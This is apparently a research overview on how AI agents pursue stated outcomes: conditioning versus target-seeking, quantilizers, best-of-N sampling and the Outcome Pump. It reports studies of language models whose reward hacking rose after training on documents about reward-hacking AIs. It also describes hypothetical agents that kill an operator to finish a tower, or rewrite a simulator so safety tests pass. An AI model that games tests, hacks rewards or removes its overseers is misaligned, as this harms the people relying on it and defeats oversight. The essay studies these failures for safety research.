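The good examples had a much larger effect than the bad ones, and only the good examples affected questions the documents didn't cover. The increase to 51% may therefore reflect what the model learned about particular situations more than a general change in its character. The increase was also far too small to make the documents true, since the AIs in them misbehaved every time.

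After the same further training, and with a prompt to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model chose the bad action 34% of the time, while the model trained on good examples chose it 9% of the time. Even the model trained on bad examples did better than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier to remove later. But when they added the bad examples only towards the end of the initial training, some of the harm lasted. These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, so the percentages are weak evidence of what a more capable system would do in a real situation.

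### Conditioning on a description or pursuing a target?

The behaviour in both studies looks more like conditioning than target-seeking. Tice and colleagues describe a model's tendencies as the range of behaviour it draws on when "conditioned to act as a particular persona". The documents change that persona, and the model can act accordingly without having the goal of making the documents true.

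A calculation shows how this could produce Hu and colleagues' result. Suppose their largest model sometimes acts as a careful assistant, which hacks 2% of the time, and sometimes as a reward-seeker, which hacks 15% of the time. If it acts as the reward-seeker on 21% of tasks, it hacks 4.7% of the time overall. If the documents raise that share to 55%, the overall rate rises to about 9%, even though each character still hacks at the same rate.

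The models' written reasoning complicates this explanation. After training on the documents about a reward-hacking Claude, the largest model reasoned about maximising its reward in 7.3% of cases, up from 0.5%. It appears to be pursuing reward rather than trying to make the documents accurate. Conditioning can lead a model to take on a character, which can then pursue its own goals.

The documents about an honest Claude also raised the amount of such reasoning, to 2.2%, even though hacking fell. Some of them said that following the user's intentions was the best way to maximise reward. The model seems to have learned both the goal of maximising reward and a harmless way to pursue it, rather than just repeating the behaviour it had read about.

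An experimenter could tell conditioning from target-seeking by stating an outcome and separately varying how common an action is and how well it works. In the courier example, if the motorway became more popular but no faster, a model conditioning on arriving by noon should choose it more often, while a target-seeking model should choose it as often as before.

The experimenter could also present the same outcome once as a prediction ("the parcel is expected by noon") and once as a wish ("the customer wants the parcel by noon"). An ordinary planner should treat the prediction as information about traffic or habits, and might choose the cheaper route because the parcel is likely to be on time anyway. The wish should make it more willing to pay the toll. A model that takes the motorway equally often in both cases would be treating the prediction as an instruction. Neither Hu and colleagues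 nor Tice and colleagues made this comparison, because their documents only described how AI systems behave and never asked the model to bring anything about.

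## What is missing when an agent is given only an outcome as its objective?

An agent that knows only which outcome to bring about doesn't know how much that outcome is worth relative to everything else it might affect. If a customer tells a courier only "I want the parcel by noon", she can't work out whether to pay the toll. When she planned in the ordinary way, she valued arriving on time at 10 units, so each extra percentage point of probability was worth 0.1 units, in tolls or anything else.

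She can use the same rate to decide when to give up. Suppose she is stuck in traffic at 11:50, and hiring a motorcycle would raise her chance of arriving by noon from zero to 2%. If arriving by noon is worth 10 to her, she should pay up to 0.2 for the motorcycle. A target-seeker would hire it at any price, because 2% is higher than zero.

She also needs to know what to leave alone. She could save time by driving along the hard shoulder, the strip of a motorway reserved for emergencies, but she might hold up an ambulance. A price for tolls doesn't cover this, and the customer is unlikely to mention it.

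### The Outcome Pump

In *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* (2007), Yudkowsky imagines an Outcome Pump, a device with a time machine that resets time until a stated event happens. If its owner specifies heads and flips a coin, the coin comes up heads. The device conditions the whole world on the stated event, including chance events. The lottery player who conditioned on receiving 10 couldn't reproduce the lucky draws in her records, but she would win every time with an Outcome Pump.

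In the story, the pump owner's elderly mother is trapped in a burning building. He sets the pump to favour futures in which she is far from the building's centre. The gas main explodes and hurls her body into the air.

His setting is graded, so greater distances count for more, which favours an explosion over a rescue. A yes-or-no condition would preserve the relative odds of the ways she could get out, but those odds may be bad too. Suppose that without the pump there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a neighbour carries her out, a 1 in 500 chance that she falls to her death from a window, and no other way out. If the pump conditions on "she is outside", she has a two in three chance of dying. The pump's owner in Yudkowsky's story gets this result when he tries again and forbids explosions.

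The pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and it almost always resets futures in which someone presses the button. A burning beam kills the owner before he can reach it. This future satisfies the condition because nobody presses the button, and the condition doesn't distinguish between being unable to press it and not wanting to.

Yudkowsky then lists things the owner cares about but never mentioned, such as his mother's injuries, her state of mind and the life of the family dog. The owner would give up the dog to save his mother, but would rather not. Yudkowsky concludes that no wish is safe unless it includes an entire human morality, though he exempts genies that aren't very powerful or intelligent. How much a wish can go wrong also depends on how unlikely the stated outcome was to begin with.

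### How much protection conditioning gives

Conditioning multiplies an action's old probability by its success rate and divides by the overall success rate, $P(G)$. A success rate is at most 1, so for a single choice, conditioning can make an action at most $1/P(G)$ times as likely as before. The same limit holds for a whole sequence of actions if their consequences are certain, because an agent that imitates successful attempts then reproduces those attempts in the same proportions.

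Suppose the courier drives on the hard shoulder once in 10,000 trips. If she conditions on an outcome that happens half the time anyway, driving on the hard shoulder can become at most twice as likely, or 1 in 5,000. If the outcome also happens only once in 10,000 trips, driving on the hard shoulder can become up to 10,000 times as likely, which would mean every trip, so the limit gives no protection. She reaches that limit when driving on the hard shoulder always produces the outcome and nothing else does.

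A chance event can remove the protection even when the outcome is common. Suppose that on half of her trips the road is clear and she arrives by noon. On the other half, she meets a traffic jam and can arrive by noon only by using the hard shoulder, which she normally does in one jam out of 10,000. Her overall chance of arriving by noon is just over 50%, so conditioning on arrival once, before she leaves, can at most double her chance of using the hard shoulder. But if she conditions again in a jam, where her chance of success is 1 in 10,000, she always takes the hard shoulder, so she uses it on half of all trips.

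Target-seeking has no such limit, even for a single choice. If the hard shoulder gave her a 90.1% chance of arriving and the ordinary lanes gave her 90%, she would take the hard shoulder every time. Repeated conditioning moves towards the same result.

*The murderous shortcut* (Kwa, 2024) shows how conditioning can go badly wrong when success is rare. In its example, an AI agent has to build a tower by placing a number of toy bricks in a row. Before conditioning, the agent places a normal brick a quarter of the time, places a wobbly brick a quarter of the time, and does nothing almost half the time. Once in $10^{20}$ steps, it presses a button that kills the human operator and also places a brick. The paper then conditions the agent on finishing the tower.

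In one version of the game, the agent is allowed to use wobbly bricks. At 75 bricks, the chance that it kills the operator is still only about $10^{-18}$. In the other version, the operator knocks over any tower with a wobbly brick in it, unless the agent has killed him first. Killing him lets the agent use both kinds of brick from then on, which roughly doubles its chance of success at every later step. At 75 bricks, the agent is over 99% likely to kill him.

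In both versions, success is too unlikely for the $1/P(G)$ limit to protect the operator. He is safe in the first version only because killing him would hardly help the agent succeed. Kwa expects other acts that increase an agent's power, such as copying itself onto 1,000 servers, to resemble the second version. He also points out that the model leaves out human oversight and much else.

### Quantilizers

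A designer can choose how much protection to keep by choosing a more or less probable condition. Jessica Taylor, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed one such design, the *quantilizer*. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) explains that a quantilizer starts with a trusted distribution of actions, such as those a person would be likely to take. It ranks the actions by expected value and picks at random from the best fraction $q$.

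Suppose a dispatcher has 1,000 route plans written by careful couriers. A 10% quantilizer ranks them and picks one of the best 100 at random. If one plan involves driving on the hard shoulder, its chance of being picked is at most 1 in 100, compared with 1 in 1,000 if the choice were made at random from all the plans.

This is conditioning on the statement "my action is among the best tenth". The statement is about the agent's choice and not about how things turn out, so the agent doesn't count on luck. Its probability under the trusted distribution is $q$, so no action becomes more than $1/q$ times as likely. For any harm that the ranking overlooks,

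$$\text{expected harm from the quantilizer} \le \frac{1}{q} \times \text{expected harm from the trusted distribution}$$

Taylor proves that, among all methods that keep within this limit, quantilizing achieves the highest expected value according to the ranking.

*When to use quantilization* (Carey, 2019) works out when this is better than either imitating people or optimising fully. Subtracting the largest possible hidden harm from the visible value gives a guaranteed result. Suppose the careful couriers do 0.1 units of hidden harm on average:

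| Plans considered | Average visible value | Largest expected hidden harm | Guaranteed value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them (imitation) | 5 | 0.1 | 4.9 |
| Best 10% | 8 | 1 | 7 |
| Best 1% | 9 | 10 | −1 |

The calculation assumes that hidden effects can only be harmful. If the couriers' plans also do a lot of hidden good, a quantilizer may keep most of the harm and lose the good. Carey concludes that if hidden effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only imitation has any guarantee.

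Quantilizers don't supply the missing exchange rate either. Suppose careful couriers pay the 5-unit toll on one morning in five, an average of 1 unit a morning. A 10% quantilizer that ranks plans only by arrival time may spend up to ten times that average, or 10 units a morning, so it could pay the toll every morning without exceeding its limit. The limit is useful against rare disasters but not against ordinary costs that the designer forgot to count.

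### Disasters in a trusted distribution

The dispatcher may not know that any of the plans are dangerous. If couriers use the hard shoulder once in 10,000 trips, someone who watches 100 trips has a 99% chance of never seeing it. A 1% quantilizer could still choose it once in 100 trips. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for language-model agents with a program that searches an agent's possible action sequences, down to a chosen probability, and finds unsafe ones that ordinary sampling misses.

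Another problem is that the trusted distribution is usually a machine's imitation of people. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) studies agents that are penalized according to their KL divergence from such an imitation. Suppose a person would never use the hard shoulder, but the imitation gives it a probability of 1 in 10,000. An agent that matches the imitation exactly incurs no penalty, although its KL divergence from the person is infinite.

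In an unfamiliar situation, an ideal imitator has to give some weight to many things the person would never do, because it has no records that rule them out. Cohen and colleagues prove that an agent can exploit this by waiting for something simple but unprecedented to happen, then pursuing almost the maximum reward while its KL divergence from the imitator stays small. Adding training data reduces the problem extremely slowly. They also trained a language model to pursue reward while staying close to an imitator, and found that it exploited the weight the imitator gave to simple behaviour, with results they call bad but not catastrophic. They propose using an imitator that asks for help when it is uncertain, though nobody can yet compute it exactly.

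One could also trust several distributions a little instead of one completely. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) describes a system that draws an answer from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability that is low if too few models were likely to produce it. After $R$ rejections, the system gives no answer. Its risk is at most $R$ times the average risk of the safest $s$ models, even if no one has identified which models those are.

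Suppose one of three models gives a harmful answer half the time, while the other two give it once in a million tries. Picking a model at random would produce that answer one time in six. With $s = 2$ and ten tries, consensus sampling produces it at most once in 100,000 times. The method fails if all the models share a flaw, and it often gives no answer if safe models word their answers differently.

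### Using the same limit repeatedly

According to MIRI's summary, quantilizers do badly in repeated games. Suppose a warehouse has three safety checks, and careful staff independently skip each one on 10% of days to save time. They skip all three on one day in 1,000, and accidents happen only on those days. A 10% quantilizer that ranks by speed and decides about each check separately will skip all three every day. If it ranks plans for the whole day, it will skip all three on one day in 100.

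Choosing whole plans works better, but it becomes harder as plans get longer. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* (Kosoy, 2018) extends quantilizers to sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that the hidden harm is a separate penalty at each step. That assumption fails in the warehouse, because skipping one check does no harm on its own. Training a quantilizer is also an open problem, according to one of the people behind a proposal for risk-averse AI systems, who commented on the newsletter of Forethought, a research organisation.

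### How much optimisation is safe?

A close relative of the quantilizer, *best-of-N sampling*, is already common. A language model writes N answers and a scoring program picks the best. No answer can become more than N times as likely, because it has to appear among the N. But the benefit grows much more slowly than this limit. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) analyses a simplified case in which the quality of answers follows a bell curve. Even a perfect scorer then gains only as follows:

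| Answers written | Expected quality of the best (standard deviations above average) | Largest increase in the probability of a harmful answer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.5 | 10 times |
| 100 | 2.5 | 100 times |
| 10,000 | 3.9 | 10,000 times |

Real scorers make mistakes, so the highest scores may go to answers they have overrated. According to *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), selecting more strictly for high scores keeps helping if exceptional quality is more common than very large scoring errors. As these errors become relatively more common, stricter selection first becomes useless and then does harm.

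*From Curiosity to Caution* therefore argues for pessimistic selection, which marks down answers whose scores are uncertain. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (2025) proposes a sampling method that penalises chi-squared distance from the original model, the same distance that limits conditioning.

In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) ask how much a designer would have to specify to make full optimisation safe. They imagine a coding agent that runs a power grid and earns reward for fewer outages and for passing simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then rewrites the simulator so that the tests still pass. A designer can forbid these actions once someone has thought of them, but there are too many such possibilities to list.

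There is a proven lower limit on how much information about people's preferences an objective must contain to be safe, if it scores only outcomes and a very capable agent pursues it. The limit rises as safe outcomes become rarer and as each outcome becomes less likely to be attainable. Suppose, in the simplest case, that one outcome in 1,000 is safe, each outcome has a one in a million chance of being attainable, and the designer will settle for a safe result half the time. The objective then needs about 4 million bits, or only half a megabyte.

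Marklund and colleagues expect the real figure to be prohibitively large, because an outcome for the coding agent is a whole future history that might take terabytes to describe. Their basic proof also assumes that learning how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. They extend it to groups of similar outcomes, but still assume that nothing learned about one group applies to another. People generalise much better than that. Someone who knows that one explosion is bad doesn't need to be told that another would be bad too.

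They also prove what they call "Goldilocks' Law". Under a mild condition, however little information is available, optimising some objective to some limited degree does better than acting without any information. The proof doesn't provide a way to find the right degree.

### When the outcome is improbable, certain or mistaken

Conditioning gives little protection when the outcome is improbable, and measurement errors matter more. If Yudkowsky's pump has a one in a million chance of breaking down and the requested outcome has a one in a billion chance of occurring, the resets are 1,000 times as likely to stop because of a breakdown as because the outcome occurred. Similarly, a machine conditioned on "the scanner records a delivery by noon" may imitate couriers who scanned the parcel without delivering it.

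An agent without an exchange rate can't work out when an improbable outcome is no longer worth pursuing, so it needs another reason to stop. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (2025) found that language-model agents became much safer, with little loss of helpfulness, when they had an explicit option to quit risky or ambiguous tasks. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) describes an idealised agent that hands control to trusted mentors whenever its estimate of future value falls to a set level.

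If the outcome is already certain, conditioning on it changes nothing, so the agent carries on as usual. A target-seeker would also have nothing left to gain if it were certain, but it may never be. A target-seeking courier who is 99.9% sure that the parcel went to the right door would drive back to check, and then check again, even though removing the last 0.1% of doubt is worth only 0.01 if the delivery is worth 10.

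A stated outcome can also be a mistaken forecast. Suppose the clerk posts "by noon" without noticing that the customer is out until three. A courier who takes this as a target pays the toll to arrive while the customer is out. If she conditions on it instead, she may overestimate the chance that the roads are clear. A forecast may also describe something nobody wants. If the clerk predicts that 12 vans will be late this week, drivers should not slow down to make the prediction come true.

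### Asking and inferring

The courier can avoid some of these mistakes by asking whether the speaker meant a forecast or an instruction. Suppose she finds a note with the words "parcel by noon". She thinks there is a 70% chance that it is an instruction from a customer for whom punctuality is worth 20, and a 30% chance that it is the clerk's forecast, in which case punctuality is worth the usual 10.

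| | If it is an instruction | If it is a forecast | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road | 10 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Motorway | 13 | 4 | 10.3 |
| Ask, then choose | 13 | 5 | 10.6 |

If she doesn't ask, she should take the motorway. Asking is worth 0.3 units, because it saves her 1 unit in the 30% of cases where she would have paid the toll needlessly. She shouldn't make a phone call that costs more than 0.3. If the mistake cost 1,000 units instead of 1, asking would be worth 300.

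The opposing view is that a capable agent shouldn't need to ask, because it can infer people's unstated objections from context. Couriers stay off the hard shoulder without customers telling them to. A language model is trained on a great deal of text about what people mind, whereas the Outcome Pump has only scanners and a photograph. An agent that asked about every toll would also be of little use.

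Yudkowsky would accept much of this. In a note he added in 2024, he says the story is about how much information an agent's *values* must contain, not what an AI could understand or predict. A target-seeking courier may know that the customer would hate her to block an ambulance, but this knowledge affects her choice only if it changes the probability of arriving by noon.

Inference therefore helps an agent that is trying to do what the speaker wants and treats the stated outcome as evidence of that, rather than pursuing the outcome alone. The agent still has to judge when its inference is good enough. It can estimate what most customers think of a 5-unit toll from many ordinary deliveries, but it has less evidence about a plan no courier has tried. Marklund and colleagues suggest that an agent might keep learning people's preferences while it works, which would let it ask about such a plan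 before carrying it out.
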